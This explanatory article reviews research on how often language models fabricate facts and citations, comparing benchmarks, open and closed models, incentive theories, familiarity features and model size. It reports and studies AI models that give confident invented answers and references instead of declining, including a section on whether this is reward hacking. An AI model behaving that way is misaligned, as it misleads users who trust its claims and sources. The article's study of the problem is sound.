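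The open DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 closed models. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models fabricated 78.6% and 89.2% of the time. These results support Naser's conclusion that the rates of open and closed models overlap, even with flagships included, although a closed model again had the lowest rate.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found a much clearer gap. When they asked for five citations on a topic, their program could confirm 38% of those from Claude Sonnet and 24% of those from GPT-4o, but only 9% for Qwen 2.5-14B and 7% for Llama 3.1-8B. However, the two open models are small, so size could explain the whole difference.

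### Does asking for a list stop a model from declining?

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate in Naser's audit, at 56.8%, but one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, at 26%. The rates differ partly because declining to answer lowers a model's rate on AA-Omniscience but doesn't count in Naser's audit. Haiku gave about 16 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, so about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, close to its rate in Naser's audit.

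Haiku's low rate on AA-Omniscience therefore came from declining often, and there is some evidence that it declines less often when asked for references. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, it declined only 14.9% of requests, compared with 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions when Epoch AI asked them with no added instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the reference requests, so a model can still decline often on this task. The other 24 models each declined less than 3%.

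Zhao and colleagues asked models for exactly five citations and nearly always got five, even when the program could confirm almost none of them. When the papers also had to come from a recent period, GPT-4o still gave five every time, and almost all had dates in that period, but the program could confirm only 2% of them.

Naser's instructions told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and then to list at least eight. A model confident about fewer than eight could not follow both instructions. Naser also ran a control in which the prompt told models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser took this as evidence that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but it mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction not to cite.

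None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the request, because the subjects and the models' knowledge of them also differ. A proper test would use the same topics and the same model throughout, and vary only the wording:

- "Name one paper on this topic, or say that you don't know one."
- "Name one paper on this topic."
- "List up to eight papers, and fewer if you are unsure."
- "List at least eight papers."

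If a model listed fewer papers than requested, the evaluator would count the missing entries as declined. The evaluator would then compare the number of real and invented papers at each step. If the last wording added many invented papers and few real ones, the demand for a full list would be the cause. The evaluator should also use a second set of questions that ask who wrote a particular paper, because a model asked for any paper on a topic can name one it recalls well, which may make its knowledge of the subject look more reliable than it is.

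### How to check a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so evaluators usually separate the claims and check each one. In one widely used method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a language model extracts the claims, writes up to five search queries for each, and decides whether the results support it. SAFE uses only the short snippets in the search results, so it can reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the source page.

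*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker that opens the cited pages and PDFs to decide, for each claim, whether the source exists as described and supports the claim. In one example, a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cites the correct paper but fails because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. The checker agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about whether a source supports a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

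The result is the share of claims that fail, which is one minus precision. It has the same weakness as precision, because a model can improve its score by making only a few safe claims.

### HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. Fan and colleagues checked five claims from each response. For programming they instead counted the responses that contained at least one invented package, import or function. These are some of the failure rates, in percent, for models of late 2025:

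| Model | Weights | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Closed | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat) | Open | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 (thinking) | Open | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
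| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | Open | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The closed flagships have a clear lead here. The best one's failure rate was 22 points lower than the best open model's, and eight of the eleven closed configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without search did better than every open one. But the cheap closed models did no better than the open ones, and Haiku 4.5, which was very cautious on short questions, was among the worst.

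The very high rates for research and medicine partly reflect strict grading. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, or if any detail in the citation is wrong. A rate of 90% means that a reader who followed the citations would usually fail to confirm what the model wrote, though some of the failed claims may be true.

Failure rates rose as the conversations went on, except in programming. Each model's earlier answers are part of its input, and between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first answer appeared again later. This can't be measured with a single-question test such as AA-Omniscience.

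Fan and colleagues also tested the models on 350 short questions, and the models declined substantially more often than in the long conversations. This again suggests that the form of a request affects whether a model admits ignorance, although the two tests used different questions.

### One person's biography

Monperrus (2026) used a simpler method in *MonperrusBench*, sending models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counting the errors about his own life. He is a software researcher who is not widely known, and he can recognize a false birth date or an invented award at once. His abstract lists 29 models, but his full results have 33 entries, dated from April 2025 to February 2026.

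The thirteen models that made no errors are all closed. Each of the seven open models made at least two errors, and the highest count was ten or more. But several closed models also did badly, including Grok 4 with nine errors and Gemini 3 Pro with four.

Counting errors favors short answers. gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest biography, with at least ten errors. It was eight times as long as the shortest, which GPT-5-nano wrote without any errors. GPT-5-nano had the worst average on HalluHard, so its lack of errors here may be due more to brevity than to knowledge. The open Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognized person of that name. Monperrus called this a different kind of failure and left the model out of his ranking, so the ranking omits what may have been the most cautious open model.

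The test has an unusually reliable answer key, but it covers one person and one prompt. It would be more informative if several hundred little-known people did the same and counted correct facts as well as errors.

### Questions in Arabic

*HalluScore* tests 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, and people labeled every answer. Some questions ask for obscure facts, but 44% are designed to mislead the model. One asks in which year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, although the two never performed together. The figures below are the percentages of all questions answered with a factual hallucination.

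| Group | Models | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 8 | 25.2% (GPT-5) | 80.1% (o3) | 47.5% |
| Large open, multilingual | 5 | 54.8% (DeepSeek V3) | 61.4% (Qwen3 80B) | 58.2% |
| Small, made for Arabic | 4 | 68.7% (Allam) | 85.0% (Noon) | 78.4% |

GPT-5 and two Claude models did far better than any open model, but the large open models all beat Grok 4 and o3. The o3 result is strange because o3 got nearly three times as many questions right as o4-mini on the FACTS memory test, yet hallucinated on 80% of the Arabic questions, against 46% for o4-mini. Something in the setup, such as the limit on output length, may have affected o3's score.

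Specializing in Arabic did not make up for small size. The four Arabic models have 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and all did worse than every large open model.

All the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. The team tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and kept 327, all of which had fooled at least three models. It then wrote 500 more to target the weaknesses it had seen. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it measures resistance to trick questions as well as knowledge.

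### What search changes

The FACTS suite tests models with and without a search tool, and gives all of them the same search engine. The earlier accuracy comparison left out how often the models declined to answer. Cheng and colleagues also report this rate, so we can estimate the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. In each cell below, the first figure is from memory and the second is with search.

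| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 → 84 | 22 → 12 | 1 → 4 | 94% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 56 → 78 | 31 → 13 | 13 → 9 | 70% → 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 → 73 | 55 → 10 | 14 → 17 | 80% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 → 60 | 64 → 18 | 5 → 22 | 93% → 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 → 68 | 16 → 10 | 68 → 22 | 20% → 30% |

With search, the five models give 10 to 18 wrong answers, compared with 16 to 64 from memory. Most of the improvement comes from additional right answers. GPT-5 mini has a higher hallucination rate with search because it declines far fewer questions. A model's hallucination rate from memory therefore matters less to someone who always uses search.

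The two sets contain different questions, so these changes are only a rough guide to the effect of search. The search questions often require several steps, such as finding three boxers from the 1960 Olympics and adding up their birth years. For that set, Cheng and colleagues also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

HalluHard provides a cleaner comparison because the questions are the same with and without search. Search cut the average failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 from 53.8% to 38.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the subject. Opus's failure rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose slightly on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases.

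Search also helps less when the results are bad. *SealQA* (2025) collects factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or irrelevant pages. It has a core set chosen to challenge the leading models, a wider set of difficult questions, and a third set where the useful document is among many others. Leading models of mid-2025 did poorly even with search tools, and letting them reason for longer often didn't reliably help. Newer models may well do better on these questions, but a user still can't assume that an answer is sound just because the model searched for it.

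These results don't show whether search closes the gap between open and closed models. The published FACTS results cover only closed models, and Fan and colleagues tested open models without search because the models' developers did not offer it in their services. Comparing an open model that answers from memory with a closed model that can search would mostly measure the effect of the search tool. A fair test would give both models the same search engine, which is possible because anyone can connect an open model to one.

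### Missing sources and misreported ones

A model can cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper and misstate what it says. A made-up paper is easy to catch because a search for the title finds nothing, but someone has to read a real paper to catch a misstatement of it.

Fan and colleagues measured the two separately on the research questions. These are the percentages of claims that failed each check:

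| Model | Source wrong or missing | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search nearly eliminated bad references but left many claims without support. With search, about 53 of every 100 claims by GPT-5.2 failed, and at least 46 of those 53 cited a real source that did not fully support them. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so the models may have described papers they had not read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus, which relied more on encyclopedias. This difference probably explains part of Opus's advantage, but an encyclopedia article is not always an adequate source for a research question.

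A model can also find the right paper but get its details wrong, and checking only that the paper exists would miss these errors. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, but Sonnet did so in only 28.7%. The typical error was to give the first author correctly and invent the rest. The open DeepSeek V3.1 and the closed GPT-4o also listed the authors correctly in only 21.6% and 29.8% of such references.

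## Why do language models guess instead of declining?

A model that can recall only the first author of a paper often invents the others, when it could give that one name and decline to give the rest. The best-known explanation is from Kalai and colleagues, who argue in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 *Nature* article that pretraining leads a model to produce plausible falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Later training could remove this tendency, but most tests reward guessing, so developers have a reason to leave it in.

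In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described an investment fund. GPT-5 and Claude are closed models and DeepSeek is open-weight, and all three could have declined to answer.

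### Why pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, a model learns to assign high probability to text like its training text. Kalai and colleagues ask whether a model would still generate errors if its training text contained none. To find out, they compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of labeling statements as valid or invalid.

Half the statements in this labeling task come from the training text, so they are valid. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can do the labeling without further training, because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

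err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The chance that a statement the model generates is an error |
| err_iiv | The share of statements the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| \|V\| | The number of valid statements |
| \|E\| | The number of plausible errors |
| δ | The gap between how often the model generates statements with a probability above 1/\|E\| and how often those same statements occur in the training text |

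The proof deals with two kinds of labeling mistake. One is labeling an error as valid. When this happens, the model generates that error with probability greater than 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the labeling task. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model may also label a true statement as invalid because it assigns the statement a low probability. If such statements make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the labeling task. When δ is close to zero, about 30% of what the model generates must also be low-probability statements. Few of these can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so their share of the model's output is again about twice the 15% mislabeled in the labeling task.

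The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the statements above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model toward that correction.

For example, suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday, but people who write about it always give a date. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. If the model spreads its guesses evenly, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. That label is wrong for the true date and right for the others, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

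Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell words or mislabel misspelled ones. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which can first spell the word out in its reasoning, answered correctly.

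### Facts that appear only once

A training set never contains every birthday, and a model can't work out the missing ones from the others. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much is missing.

Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 100 times. Ten famous people account for 80 of the mentions, and 20 other people are mentioned once each. The share of once-seen facts, s, is a share of mentions rather than people, so it is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one for that person and that the remaining 99 contain nothing about them. The next mention added should likewise have about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

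This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It is accurate for large samples. With a million mentions, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability, according to a guarantee in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability:

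err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The third term allows for bad luck in the sample. If s is 20% and δ is 0, a million examples give a bound of only 7.7%, because that term takes away almost 12 points. A billion examples give 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would do almost exactly this badly, with an error rate of at most 20.0%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

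That model retains every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once. It makes mistakes only about people whose birthdays are missing from the data, and the facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. Real models also fail to recall facts that were in their training data, as the FACTS memory questions showed.

The bound also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Tests such as AA-Omniscience focus on obscure facts by design, so models should make more errors on them. The bound can't predict any model's score on such a test. Also, err corresponds to the share of wrong answers, not to the hallucination rate.

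Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of once-seen facts. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its errors. The formula suggests this effect, since greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the bound.

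The once-seen-fact argument doesn't fit references so well. Authors list their papers on home pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that models still fabricate many references, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The argument therefore doesn't explain much of what Naser, and Topaz and colleagues, found in their citation audits.

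### Why guessing pays on tests

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise invent a birthday. But on a test that reports only accuracy, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected score from guessing is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

and its score from declining is 0. Guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above a model that declined them all.

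Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains fabrications, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. An admission of ignorance would probably count as unhelpful.

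Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, as well as for publicity. People who rate answers during training may also encourage guessing. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a scoring system trained on their ratings learns the same preference.

Kalai and colleagues accept that many tests for hallucination already exist. But they complain that a model that does well on one of them may still lose to other models on dozens of better-known tests that measure only accuracy.

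### Tests that state the penalty

They propose turning the well-known tests into "open-rubric" tests by stating in each question how the grader will score wrong answers and declining. Some existing tests already subtract points for wrong answers, but usually without telling the model, so the developer has to choose one level of caution for every situation. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely when wrong answers lose no points and decline more often when they lose many, so a single model could be best at every penalty.

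Kalai and colleagues tried the double-check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers differ, to see how this would affect a developer's choices. The table shows scores per 100 SimpleQA questions without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
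| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

A developer who cares about accuracy would reject the check for all four models on the ordinary test but adopt it on the open-rubric versions. The check worked differently in the middle column, where the model was told to guess. There, it never declined and instead picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, not that a model can now decline without losing points.

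The researchers acknowledge that a model could learn to be careful on open-rubric tests, which state their scoring rules, and still guess in ordinary chats, where users almost never state a penalty for wrong answers. To find out whether this happens, testers would have to include some questions without a stated rule.

### Can a model tell when a name is unfamiliar?

A model can respond to a penalty for wrong answers only if it has some signal that its answer may be wrong. Researchers have found one such signal in several models, whose internal states differ between familiar and unfamiliar names.

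Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into separate features that ideally each stand for one concept. Some features were active when the model recognized a person or a film, and others when it didn't. Changing these features could make a chat model refuse questions about famous people or invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before post-training. Pretraining therefore seems to create the features that track familiarity, and post-training seems to connect them to declining.

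Anthropic found a related mechanism in its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to a summary in the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines by default, and features for known names suppress that default. When asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model replied that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the features for known names, it named a sport.

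A model can also guess without any interference when a name is familiar but it can't recall the relevant facts. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to name one. Karpathy's name had activated some of the features for known names, which weakened the model's default of declining, even though it apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. The model declined when the researchers suppressed those features, but this took changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so this is probably only part of the mechanism.

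The forum post reports similar features in the open-weight Gemma 2 2B, shared across languages. These features don't depend on the model's knowledge being correct. In Arabic, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features affects this wrong answer just as it affects right ones.

In the open-weight Polish Bielik models, too, familiarity with a name did not guarantee correct answers about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four of them about famous, obscure and invented people and places. A measurement taken before the model began its answer ranked a randomly chosen famous name as more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one at least 95% of the time. But the largest model gave fully correct answers about only 19 of 42 famous athletes under strict grading. A common mistake among the smaller models was to identify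 an athlete correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who never won one.

The four models almost never used the signal to decline. Out of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, only two were refusals. In a second study, Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a familiarity signal in all twelve open-weight models tested, from four families. The largest model of each family then answered 1,600 times:

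| Model | Declined, real names (of 1,200) | Declined, invented names (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 533 | 246 |
| Bielik-11B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0 | 0 |

Three of these models never declined, even though they had information that could have helped them do so. Gemma declined more than half the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time when asked about cities, so post-training may have made it more likely to decline biographical questions in particular.

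Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in Gemma directly. Making famous athletes seem unfamiliar raised the model's rate of declining from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes seem familiar lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. The experiment covers one model and one subject, and the change applied throughout the answer, so it doesn't prove that Gemma normally uses this signal to decide whether to answer. Part of the signal may also come from how the names are spelled, since a simple program could separate many of the real names from the invented ones by spelling alone.

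A signal of whether a name is familiar can't catch every fabrication. A model may have learned a lot about Toyota but not how many cars it made in a certain month. Many of the hard questions on AA-Omniscience are probably about obscure details of familiar subjects.

### Do the incentives explain why models differ?

Developers face much the same leaderboards, yet some of their models guess far more than others. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to over 90% for an older model from Liquid AI. Differences in general ability don't explain this. The website Live in the Future compares three models that scored 57 to 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but had hallucination rates of 36% (Claude Opus 4.7), 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 86% (GPT-5.5).

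Kalai and colleagues would probably reply that leaderboards encourage developers to build models that guess but don't force them to. OpenAI writes in its summary of the research that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and the *Nature* article describes methods that reduce them. A company that cares enough about reliability can use those methods and accept lower accuracy. OpenAI, for example, made both GPT-5-mini, which is cautious, and o4-mini, which guesses freely.

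AA-Omniscience changed the incentives by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell steeply within a year of the test's release. The timing fits the theory that incentives drive guessing, but Google changed many other things about its models in that year.

This reply makes the account harder to refute. If leaderboards explain why some models guess and a company's other priorities explain why others don't, almost any result would fit. Researchers could test the account convincingly by training copies of one model with different rewards for declining and keeping everything else the same.

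*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a weaker but useful test of twelve open-weight checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training. The 900 questions asked about well-known, obscure and nonexistent sources. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. The post-trained models also cited more, which gave them more chances to fabricate, so the rise is not strong evidence that post-training rewards bluffing.

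Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve checkpoints and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the result was slightly in the opposite direction. This counts against the specific prediction, though the study could still have missed an effect of the expected size.

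Unlike the comparisons of short answers and reading lists, another part of the study keeps the model fixed and changes only the request. Asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models by 48 points more than in base models. Only some of this came from the demand for a longer answer. Asking for citations still had a larger effect than asking for equally long text, by 13 or 28 points depending on the version of the analysis. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, or learning to score well without doing the task well, is a possible but unproven cause. Post-trained models may instead fabricate citations because they have learned to follow instructions, and the user asked for citations.

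### Is fabrication inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the pretraining bound does not mean every language model must fabricate. They describe a program that never fabricates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Their formula allows for this. In the unknown birthday example, if the model always responds "I don't know", it still can't recognize the true date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. But it puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the training text, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

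In this formula, "calibrated" means only that the model imitates its training text well, and declining makes it a worse imitation. The model can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense, with a stated confidence that matches how often it is right. Post-training often makes a model imitate its training text less closely. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its results well before reinforcement learning and less well afterward. The theorems therefore put no lower limit on how often a finished product fabricates. They also don't guarantee that a model can decline only the questions it would get wrong, which is hard for a model that knows a lot.

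Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models guess because of their architecture, not their incentives. In their view, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only continues text plausibly. They claim it has no internal representation of what it knows and no mechanism for withholding an answer, so better tests can change its style but can't stop it from fabricating.

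The claim about withholding an answer is hard to accept, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, often produce it even without a reminder. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and reply that declining is just another learned pattern. But a learned pattern is useful if it appears mainly when the model would otherwise be wrong, and the familiarity experiments show that models contain at least some of the information this requires. The critics are more convincing when they say that a model's confidence reflects patterns in text and not contact with the facts, as in the example of the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

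Their main evidence is the Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model decline if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments. This shows that an outside check can be enough, at least for subjects the store covers, but it doesn't show that other methods would fail. The oracle is also much like the database program that Kalai and colleagues use to argue that fabrication is avoidable.

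## Do larger models fabricate less?

A model with more parameters can store more facts, so it has fewer occasions to guess. But size doesn't seem to determine how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Jackson and colleagues found that, among the open-weight models tested in November 2025, accuracy rose clearly with total parameters, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than models of similar or larger size.

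Open models from April to June 2026 show the same pattern on version 1 of AA-Omniscience. Effort settings may differ between rows. V4 Pro's accuracy was calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.3 billion | 9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Under 380 billion | Not given | 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 25% | 28% |
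| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion | 33% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | About 43% | 94% |

Accuracy rises with size in every row that has a figure, but the hallucination rate rises and falls irregularly. The table leaves out closed models, as Artificial Analysis does in its size charts, because their sizes are usually secret.

### How many facts fit in a model

If a model can't work a fact out from other facts, it has to store that fact in its parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a founding year. If an institution could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512), however well the model reasons.

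Li cites two measurements of how much information a model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in models trained on synthetic facts, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. At 2 bits per parameter, LFM2.5-8B-A1B could store at most about 17 billion bits and GLM-5.2 about 1.5 trillion. Real models store fewer facts than these limits allow, because their parameters also encode grammar and skills such as programming, and a fact may need to appear many times in training before a model retains it. Lu and colleagues, whom Li also cites, estimated that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

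Li tested how accuracy on factual questions varies with size across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions ranged from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada). Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Release date made almost no difference once Li allowed for size, so new models are about as accurate on these questions as old ones of the same size, even though they are much better at reasoning.

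Among models whose total and active parameter counts differ, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and the active count for 41%. This makes sense if a model stores facts across all its parameters, including those it isn't using at a given moment.

Making a model larger reduces fabrication slowly if it still guesses as often when it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave about 53 wrong answers per 100 questions. With GLM-5.2's hallucination rate, it would have given about 16. To reach 16 through knowledge alone, V4 Pro would have to raise its accuracy by 40 points. At Li's rate of accuracy gain with size, that would take a model about 300 times as large. This multiple is rough because the two tests use different questions.

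### Estimating the size of closed models

Li also used the relationship in reverse, to estimate the size of closed models from their factual knowledge. The July 2026 version of the paper puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. For GLM-5.2, whose size is public, the estimate of 1.0 trillion is reasonably close to the actual 753 billion. Other estimates are far off, such as 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters.

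The first version of the paper, from April, had estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that Li's scoring did not match its description and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Replying as bojieli, Li listed alternative estimates of 2.6 and 7.8 trillion, which differed only in whether a negative score on a group of questions counted as zero. Li agreed that the paper should have given a range.

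Even a good range would not show whether larger closed models guess less. The July version counts a declined question as a missed one, so it underestimates the size of models that decline often. It estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, about a seventh of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent declining. In a plot of hallucination rates against these estimates, models that decline often would cluster at the small end, and large size would appear to cause guessing even if it had no effect.

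### Did large models "simply not learn" to decline?

*Bigger models are not the way* (oshrimpton, 2026), the blog article behind the "3x" headline, claims that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro "simply did not learn" to say "I don't know" because they are so large. It also claims that training on large volumes of factual text has been "proven" to make a model always have an answer, but it cites no study.

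V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, is less than half the size of GLM-5.2, but it guessed on about 96% of the questions it missed, slightly more than V4 Pro did. Immense size can't be the reason for its guessing. Kimi K2.6 also counts against size as the explanation, since it is larger than GLM-5.2 and still declined far more often than either DeepSeek model. The two DeepSeek models presumably share much of their training, which is a more likely cause.

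The same seems to be true of closed families, although their sizes are not public. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, Grok 4, and Artificial Analysis took this as a sign that Gemini 3 Pro was very large.

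On the three hardest of Li's seven levels of difficulty, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to 98% or 99% of the questions they didn't get right. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI released four months later, did so for 3% or 4%. Li concludes that this rate depends on a model's developer and generation.

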